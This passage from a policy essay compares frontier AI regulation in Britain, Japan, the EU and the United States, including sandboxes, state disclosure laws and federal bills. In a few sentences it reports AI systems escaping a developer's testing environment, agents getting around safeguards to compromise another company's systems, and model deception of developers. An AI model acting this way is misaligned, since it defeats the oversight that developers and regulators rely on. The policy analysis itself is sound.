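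As prime minister, Rishi Sunak said Britain would "not rush to regulate", but in February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models. Labour won the July 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie and colleagues suggest fear of losing American investment may explain why no bill followed. In October 2025 a witness told a UK Parliament committee that even the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the next year. The King's Speech of May 2026 left out the bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) notes.

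Andy Burnham, who became prime minister later in 2026, speaks about AI much more gravely than his predecessors did. On 30 November he told MPs that the world may be nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. His proposed remedy is the Manchester Compact, an agreement among the G20 countries set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact, people would keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and AI would serve beneficial ends.

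Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a domestic bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, and that the government has set no timetable for a British law. He conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit.

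A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the reason more bluntly. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected mandatory independent testing because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a British law might lead them to withhold their newest models. His argument has some merit, and Ritchie and colleagues also think that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape a market. But an international agreement needs American support. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the UN in September he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", a few hours before Burnham spoke there in favour of global principles. Waiting for an agreement before legislating therefore gives the United States something close to a veto over British law.

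The government has kept one other route open, through a clause it proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

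### Japan's promotion law

Japan's AI Promotion Act mostly organises the government's own work on AI. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister with the rest of the cabinet as members, and required a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025.

Under Article 7 of the Act, companies must try to use AI actively to make their businesses more efficient and create new industries, and they must co-operate with the government's AI measures. It is unusual for a law to require companies even to try to use a technology. Nobody needs approval to develop or release a model, and the Act contains no fines or criminal penalties for a company that ignores it.

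Under Article 16, the government is to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, consider countermeasures, and give the companies involved guidance and advice. The Act gives it no power to order a product off the market. Criminal, copyright and privacy law still apply, with their own penalties. Japan is therefore relying on existing law, much as Thierer would, but adding a mandate to investigate.

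Guidance without penalties can work where companies deal with the same ministries for decades and care about their standing with them. Foreign frontier developers have less reason to care. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real people, Japan's Cabinet Office asked the chatbot's owner to prevent this. Reuters reported that the minister in charge had received no answer and was considering every option, including legal measures. The company restricted the feature that month, but Britain's communications regulator, which can fine it, had just opened an investigation, so the episode is weak evidence that a request is enough.

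### How a sandbox works

A sandbox requires more of a government than guidance does, because officials have to decide which rule to lift, for whom and on what terms. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 set up an office that negotiates such exemptions. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The process runs roughly as follows:

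1. The company applies. It explains what the product does, which rule is in the way (here, that a licensed clinician must approve a renewal) and how it will limit the risks.
2. The office consults the agency that normally enforces the rule. If the case persuades them, the state signs an agreement that waives the rule or softens the penalty for breaking it.
3. The agreement sets conditions. Doctronic's system may renew about 190 common medicines, but not painkillers or drugs for attention disorders, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acts alone.
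4. The company reports results and problems to the office, which can end the trial.
5. The exemption expires after a year, or two with an extension. The company must then follow the ordinary rules unless the legislature has changed them.

Texas, whose AI law took effect in January 2026, lets participants stay in its sandbox for up to 36 months and requires them to report every quarter. The attorney general may not prosecute a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The law's own prohibitions, such as the one on building AI to encourage self-harm or crime, still apply.

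In October 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for evidence on a more ambitious plan, a sandbox covering the whole economy. Most British sandboxes only give advice, but under DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), ministers could suspend particular regulations for licensed companies. The department was also considering a power to make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than a full bill. In June 2026 a minister still described the lab as something that "would" exist, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The powers are now due in a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would allow live trials in a "controlled, but relaxed" setting, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *King’s Speech*.

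DSIT intends to rule out waivers for some rules, including consumer protections, workers' rights and "safety provisions". Yet its main medical example of a rule the lab might lift for a trial is a safety provision. British regulations on medical radiation require a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting a scan, so an AI system can assist a radiologist but cannot replace one. The requirement is a sensible candidate for an experiment, since hospitals can compare the system's readings with those of radiologists, but its selection suggests that DSIT will protect fewer rules than its list implies.

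Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal version in the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, name the federal regulation it wanted waived, and set out the benefits, the risks and its plan for reducing those risks. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency did not answer within 90 days, the law would presume it had no objection. A rejected company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency. Each waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals, and participants would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

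Ten years is a long time for an experiment, but the presumption of consent is more worrying, because an agency with too few experts would approve products by falling behind. Utah's officials have to be persuaded before a trial can start, whereas Cruz's bill would put the burden on the officials who want to keep the rule. Both designs are permissive, but a government that hopes to learn from a trial should want its officials to review the application first.

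### What sandboxes have achieved

Most of the evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016 and has admitted companies in cohorts. The first two cohorts drew 146 applications, according to the FCA's 2017 report on the lessons learned. The FCA accepted 50 of them, and 41 companies ran tests. About 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first cohort continued towards a wider launch.

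That figure is weak evidence that the sandbox helped. The FCA chose companies that had a genuinely new product, a likely benefit to consumers and a readiness to test, so they already had good prospects. Measuring the sandbox's effect requires comparing them with similar companies that didn't take part.

Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues addressed this in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, first published by the Bank for International Settlements in 2020. Because cohorts started at different times, they could compare companies already in the sandbox with companies that would enter later. The FCA eventually accepted both groups, so the comparison removes much of the difference in quality. Companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered, and their chance of raising any rose by about half.

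The design is good but doesn't remove selection entirely, because a company ready to enter the sandbox early may also be ready for investors early. The authors think part of the effect comes from investors learning more about a company once the regulator has looked at it. If so, some of the money may otherwise have gone to companies outside the sandbox, and the gain to the economy would be smaller than the gain to participants.

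DSIT expected companies in the AI Growth Lab to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without sandboxing, far more than the 15% increase. A raw comparison between chosen companies and the rest could easily produce a gap of that size. DSIT also said that sandboxes can bring products to market 40% faster, but that figure describes the FCA's whole innovation programme, of which the sandbox is one part, measured against standard authorisation. DSIT presents it as evidence for sandboxes that change the law, but the FCA's sandbox worked mostly through advice and limited authorisations, and the FCA cannot waive an Act of Parliament.

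Investment also doesn't measure safety. A company in a trial can raise money and still hurt its customers, and neither the funding study nor the 6.6 figure covers that harm. There is fairly good evidence that sandboxes help small companies through regulation, but much less that they reveal dangers ordinary regulators would have missed.

### Little to waive for frontier developers

A sandbox is useful to companies that a rule is holding back, such as the makers of prescription systems or delivery robots. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and Japan's Act creates no barrier either. A developer that wants to train a larger model or release it to the public therefore has almost no rules to ask a regulator to waive. It benefits indirectly, since a hospital that may use AI without a doctor's signature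 is a better customer, but the trial tests the hospital's product, not the model's other capabilities.

A sandbox's protections would not carry over easily to general-purpose models. Utah can limit Doctronic to a list of medicines and stop the trial if patients come to harm. A general-purpose model has no such list, and if the developer publishes its weights, nobody can end the trial. A government could require each frontier model to start with a small group of supervised users, and in some economic models of learning about a risky technology, a limited trial before wide release is better. But if the developer needs permission to leave the sandbox, the scheme amounts to prior authorisation, which supporters of permissive regulation want to avoid.

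Supporters can reply that a sandbox also trains the regulator. Nuthi expects sandboxes to raise sector regulators' expertise, and DSIT says its lab would help regulators with skills gaps. This is plausible, and a medicines regulator that has watched an AI system renew thousands of prescriptions should write better rules on the subject than one that has only read about it. But much of that knowledge is specific and would help very little in judging whether a model could assist someone in making a pathogen.

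Britain has built that kind of skill without waiving any rules. Its AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before release with the developers' agreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has said that it "moves as quickly as a tech startup", according to Ritchie and colleagues. But the institute is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee it access to a new model, or any action when its assessment differs from the developer's. More sandboxes would not change that, because a company that declines to co-operate is not breaking any rule.

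## The case for free release with duties to disclose and report

Britain's AI Security Institute sees a new model before release only if the developer agrees. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make some disclosure compulsory. Developers there may still release a model without permission, but the largest must publish how they manage its dangers and report serious incidents to the state. The leading proposals in Congress build on these laws.

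### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It endorses no particular law, but bases its principles on "trust but verify".

The authors found "systemic opacity" in key areas, including gaps in what developers disclose about their data, safety practices, pre-release testing and the effects of their models after release. They also think the science of evaluating models is immature. A legislature that wrote detailed safety rules under these conditions would largely be guessing, so the authors recommend policies that produce evidence for better rules later.

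Under their scheme, developers would publish information to standards that policymakers set. The scheme would protect outside researchers who test models from legal action (a "safe harbour") and employees who raise concerns from retaliation. A reporting system for adverse events, like those for the side effects of medicines, would collect reports of harms that appear only when models are in use. Existing regulators may already have the power to deal with many of these harms. Thierer also wants to apply existing law first, but under this scheme the state collects the information it needs to see where that law falls short.

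Under this approach, modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries count as evidence, alongside harm that people have already suffered. The state may therefore act on a predicted risk before anyone is harmed, as long as the action is proportionate.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and its successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The two bills address many of the same issues, but SB 53's requirements are considerably lighter.

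| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions, and reviewed every year |
| Report on each new model | Statement of compliance to the attorney general | Public transparency report, at or before release |
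| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | Much the same |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm or imminent danger, 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |
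| Outside audit | Every year | None; the developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who buy enough computation to train a covered model | No duty |
| Unsafe models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such rule |

The last row shows the most precautionary part of SB 1047. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without applying for a licence, but the state could have sued them if they misjudged it. SB 53 does not require models to pass any such test.

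*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine schemes for governing frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the shutdown duty as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. The duty went well beyond anything EU negotiators considered for the AI Act, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes it. Outside evaluation came closer to passing. Legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

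The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Critics had also complained that a fixed computation threshold would become outdated. SB 53 replaced SB 1047's training-cost test with a revenue test but kept the same computation threshold, so the complaint still applies.

The maximum fine also shrank. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer subject to its main duties.

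SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, as well as to publish it. If the developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, it has broken the law. Because this duty depends on what the developer promises, a developer can limit it by promising very little.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes the same approach with a few stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. But the Act has no whistleblower provisions, and legislators removed its requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

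Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in the summer of 2026. It has New York's deadline and penalties, and it also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for audits in the two earlier laws without success. SB 315 also strengthens whistleblower protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an employee who reports a concern anonymously must get a monthly update on it, and the company's directors must get a quarterly summary of such reports. This makes it harder for managers to ignore a warning.

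SB 53, the first of the three laws to take effect, has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether states will enforce these laws or whether companies will comply when it is inconvenient.

### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have brought much of this into federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The bill used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, required published frameworks and transparency reports, and adopted California's incident deadlines. Its main addition was a system of federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations. A large developer would have had to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that, to check whether it was complying and whether its precautions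 were adequate.

In return, for three years no state could have enforced a law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. This was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, because states could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI. It was also a better bargain for the states than the White House framework of March 2026, which offered no federal duties in exchange. But development and use are hard to separate. States could probably still have enforced a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but perhaps not one that required changes to a chatbot's training.

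Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but concluded that its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that another safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

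The sponsors rewrote it quickly. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. It shortens the general incident deadline to 72 hours. It also counts a model's deception of its own developer as a reportable incident if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk, a category that the June draft had left out. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, with revenue and AI spending measured over the previous three years:

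| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report with each release; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published framework; yearly audit of compliance with it; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment of whether its safety practices are adequate |

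Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below it. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the top tier holds roughly five companies and the bottom tier has no minimum revenue. Under the June draft, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties.

The bill remains permissive, although its registration requirement resembles prior authorisation. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, but the statement covers only matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety.

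A less noticed weakness of the bill is that the official in charge may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back under it. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended thresholds that governments can revise or replace as the technology changes.

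Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the new preemption clause covers only the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addresses, and leaves states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. This won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. But SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 deal with catastrophic risk, so the narrower clause probably still displaces most of what they require.

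### OpenAI's blueprint and the November outline

OpenAI supports a federal law of this kind. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) recommends what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which states work out the rules and Congress then adopts them nationwide. The company accepts yearly audits, whistleblower protection and enforceable penalties, and says the law should not give developers a blanket exemption from liability. It also wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks.

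The most distinctive proposal would require the most capable models to go through evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

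This is about as far as a permissive regime can go towards testing before release, and it would put real pressure on a developer who ignored a bad result. The deadline rule has the same fault as the one in Senator Cruz's sandbox bill, because delay counts as consent. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the more basic problem that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. OpenAI partly anticipates this by asking that CAISI's duties grow in stages.

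OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents is also limited to those "involving deployed models", yet some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that nobody had released. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin describes a system that broke out of its developer's testing environment the week of the announcement. The FRONTIER Act's reporting system covers incidents from a developer's internal use of a model, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would leave internal use mostly to periodic outside assessments.

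On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the latest House plan, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office, the act would set "a floor – not a ceiling", so that states could adopt stronger rules. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

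None of these plans is close to becoming law. The Great American AI Act never got past a discussion draft. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on its wording in November. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

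### Whether the safety practices have to be adequate

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks these laws regulate the wrong thing. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A developer writes its own framework, and the law requires the developer to follow it. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it.

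ARI gives no examples, but the companies' own documents contain some. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires of its own models. The new version stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so that the security standard for its next level of models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released its first model under that standard.

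Both changes may have been reasonable, since companies learn which precautions are useful, and OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment publicly. But a disclosure law would not have prevented either change. Both companies published their new versions, which is most of what such a law requires. The FRONTIER Act would also require companies to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change, and the state laws have similar rules.

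ARI's claim describes the state laws fairly well. CSIS found that every scheme it compared requires developers to take steps against catastrophic risk, so their duties go beyond disclosure. But none of the three state laws specifies how safe those steps must make a model. SB 1047 set a rough standard by barring releases that carried an unreasonable risk.

The claim fits the FRONTIER Act less well. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed assessor would judge whether their precautions are adequate and recommend corrections. The assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not fixed it. The assessor would therefore have a strong reason to be frank, even though the developer pays its fees.

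But the bill defines "adequate" fairly leniently. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. A developer who expects its model to cure major diseases could use that test to justify a substantial chance of disaster. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the risk.

ARI welcomed the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), but its minimum conditions are much stricter. The government would set binding standards, developers would have to test models and put adequate safeguards in place before release, and officials could pause or restrict a model under a defined procedure. At first the government would also do the checking, because a market of independent assessors does not yet exist. Such a regime would be fairly precautionary.

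In September 2026, more than eight months after California's law took effect, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies followed even their own commitments. The sponsors of the three state laws were also uneasy. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent checks on compliance. Their own laws do not require companies to slow down. They made the call after reports that OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

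Defenders of disclosure can accept much of this and still think regulation should begin there. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. A binding standard written in 2024 might well have required tests that are useless now. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies' promises and spot the weak ones.

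Disclosure duties also make some kinds of dishonesty punishable. Without them, a company that exaggerates its safety testing risks little more than embarrassment, or perhaps a case under consumer law. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements or conveying false impressions in transparency reports, with a maximum fine of $1 million for each day a violation continues. Proving that a company knew its statement was false would be hard without inside information, so this duty depends a good deal on auditors and whistleblowers. It also would not penalize a company that honestly reports poor precautions.

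Duties to disclose and report cost companies little, at least for now. CSIS observes that the bills that became law match what the industry already does, while the most demanding proposals failed. Start-ups are largely exempt. But if the laws mostly require existing practice, they probably change little at the leading laboratories while conditions are calm. They matter more if a company wants to stop those practices, since it can no longer do so quietly.

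The argument from evidence is the strongest of these, though evidence is only useful if someone can act on it. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, describes the danger accurately in its transparency report, and releases the model anyway. If its framework allowed the release, the developer has met its duties under SB 53, and the law gives California no power to stop the release even though the state knows about the danger.

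## The case for preparing powers now and using them later

SB 53 lets California receive warnings about AI but doesn't give it the power to act on them. Winter and Bullock want governments to have that power. Under their strategy, "radical optionality", governments would spend public money now on the staff, information and legal authority they would need to regulate later, and leave AI companies mostly unregulated in the meantime.

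### Four assumptions and a long lead time

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They call such AI "transformative".
2. Nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
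4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

The second assumption is a reason not to write detailed rules yet, the third is a reason not to leave everything to existing law, and the fourth is a reason to start preparing now. More money would speed up some of the preparation, especially hiring people whom AI companies may offer many times a civil servant's salary, but an agency can't gain several years' experience in an emergency, however much it spends.

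Governments also tend to notice fast growth late. Winter and Bullock point to the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept forecasting that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. They expect an unprepared government to make the same mistake with AI, then panic and regulate harshly and badly.

The fourth assumption can also weaken their case. If capacity takes five years to build and transformative AI arrives in two, preparation alone will come too late. They accept that a "substantive regulatory response" may be necessary if such systems are imminent and serious dangers are appearing, so the strategy partly assumes there will be enough time.

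The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on these preparations, as long as they don't hold back innovation. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worthwhile if the other 5% improves how such a large transition goes. In expected-value terms, a 5% chance of success justifies a measure if success would bring more than twenty times its cost. When the stakes are this high, nearly any measure passes that test, so it gives little help in choosing between them. Governments also have few experts and little legislative time, and a large budget does not remove those limits.

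### What the policies would let a government do

Most of the policies on their list are familiar, and some already exist in part.

| Policy | What it would let a government do |
|---|---|
| Transparency and reporting duties | Read developers' public safety plans, and privately receive details too sensitive to publish |
| Audits | Check whether a developer's plan is adequate and whether the developer follows it |
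| Whistleblower protection | Hear about a danger from employees, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Information sharing | Compare test results with allies, and let companies discuss safety without breaching competition law |
| Flexible rules and definitions | Change what a law covers without passing another one |
| Evaluations | Test models itself, and pay for independent testers |
| Security standards | Keep foreign states and criminals from stealing a model before anyone can control its use |
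| Better hiring | Staff all of the above, and call up private-sector experts in an emergency |
| Narrow, late preemption | Keep state laws in force until there are federal rules to replace them |

Reporting duties are among the least burdensome of these powers. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the contents, but the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A new rule could require more useful information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development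 inside frontier labs*, for example, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides up its computing power.

Whistleblower protection fills a gap in existing law. SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risk, and California's general protections apply mainly to reports of lawbreaking. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the federal government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no law has been broken. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in software. A company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law.

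All the other preparations depend on hiring experts. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss how a properly funded American institute would evaluate models, set standards, and help write security requirements into government contracts, as the Pentagon already does for its suppliers. They also worry that Europe is regulating without the expertise to enforce its rules.

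### How a permissive law can adapt

SB 1047 illustrates why a fixed definition is risky. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. If the bill had become law, California would have needed new legislation to change that threshold.

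A legislature can avoid this by letting an agency update the threshold. An analysis for the California Assembly describes amendments to SB 1047 that would have let a state body redefine "covered model" from 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of that bill gave the attorney general a similar power, but the final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The EU went further by letting the European Commission amend the AI Act's threshold, subject to a veto by the Parliament or member states. Agencies act faster than legislatures but answer less directly to voters, and start-ups reasonably want to know that an official can't suddenly bring them under the law.

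Another approach is an "if-then" rule, which imposes a duty once a model shows a certain capability. SB 53 contains a version of this, requiring a large developer's framework to include thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a voluntary version in November 2026. Companies would agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

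A legislature creates reserve powers in advance, and officials use them only if a stated condition is met. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The emergency authority in the SAFE AI Act outline would be an American equivalent with a narrower trigger.

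Review dates and sunset clauses deal with laws that nobody gets round to changing. California's Department of Technology must assess SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature. A review can leave a law unchanged, but a sunset clause ends the law unless legislators renew it. A commentary in Lawfare supports time limits because hasty rules for new technology tend to be wrong and can outlast that technology. Sunsets can also limit deregulation. The Great American AI Act, for example, would have blocked certain state laws for only three years. Legislators can also delay the start of a duty. The July 2025 version of SB 53 put off its audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis.

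### From a measurement to a duty

The EU's threshold shows how a trigger works in practice. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose the first stage of a model's training uses just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports estimates that such later training takes 10 to 20% of the total computation. At 20%, the total comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The model therefore exceeds the threshold because the EU counts cumulative computation, but it would not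 if the law counted only the first stage.

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model that reaches the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

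The chain depends on its proxy, and computation is becoming a worse one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Its strength came largely from reinforcement learning and from "thinking" longer when a user asked it something, which a count of training computation leaves out. The problem has since grown. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. The EU's lower threshold should catch more of these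 models, but it will also cover many that are no longer close to the frontier.

Measuring capability directly avoids relying on the proxy but can lead to disputes about the test. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models need more computation to succeed at longer tasks, so a test with a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first and can make a model look weaker than it is. A developer could run a test with a small computing budget, report the result honestly and stay below the trigger. Outsiders may be unable to check the result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an independent review of an Anthropic risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a duty triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. Pretraining loss is harder to dispute, but it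 doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, through which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

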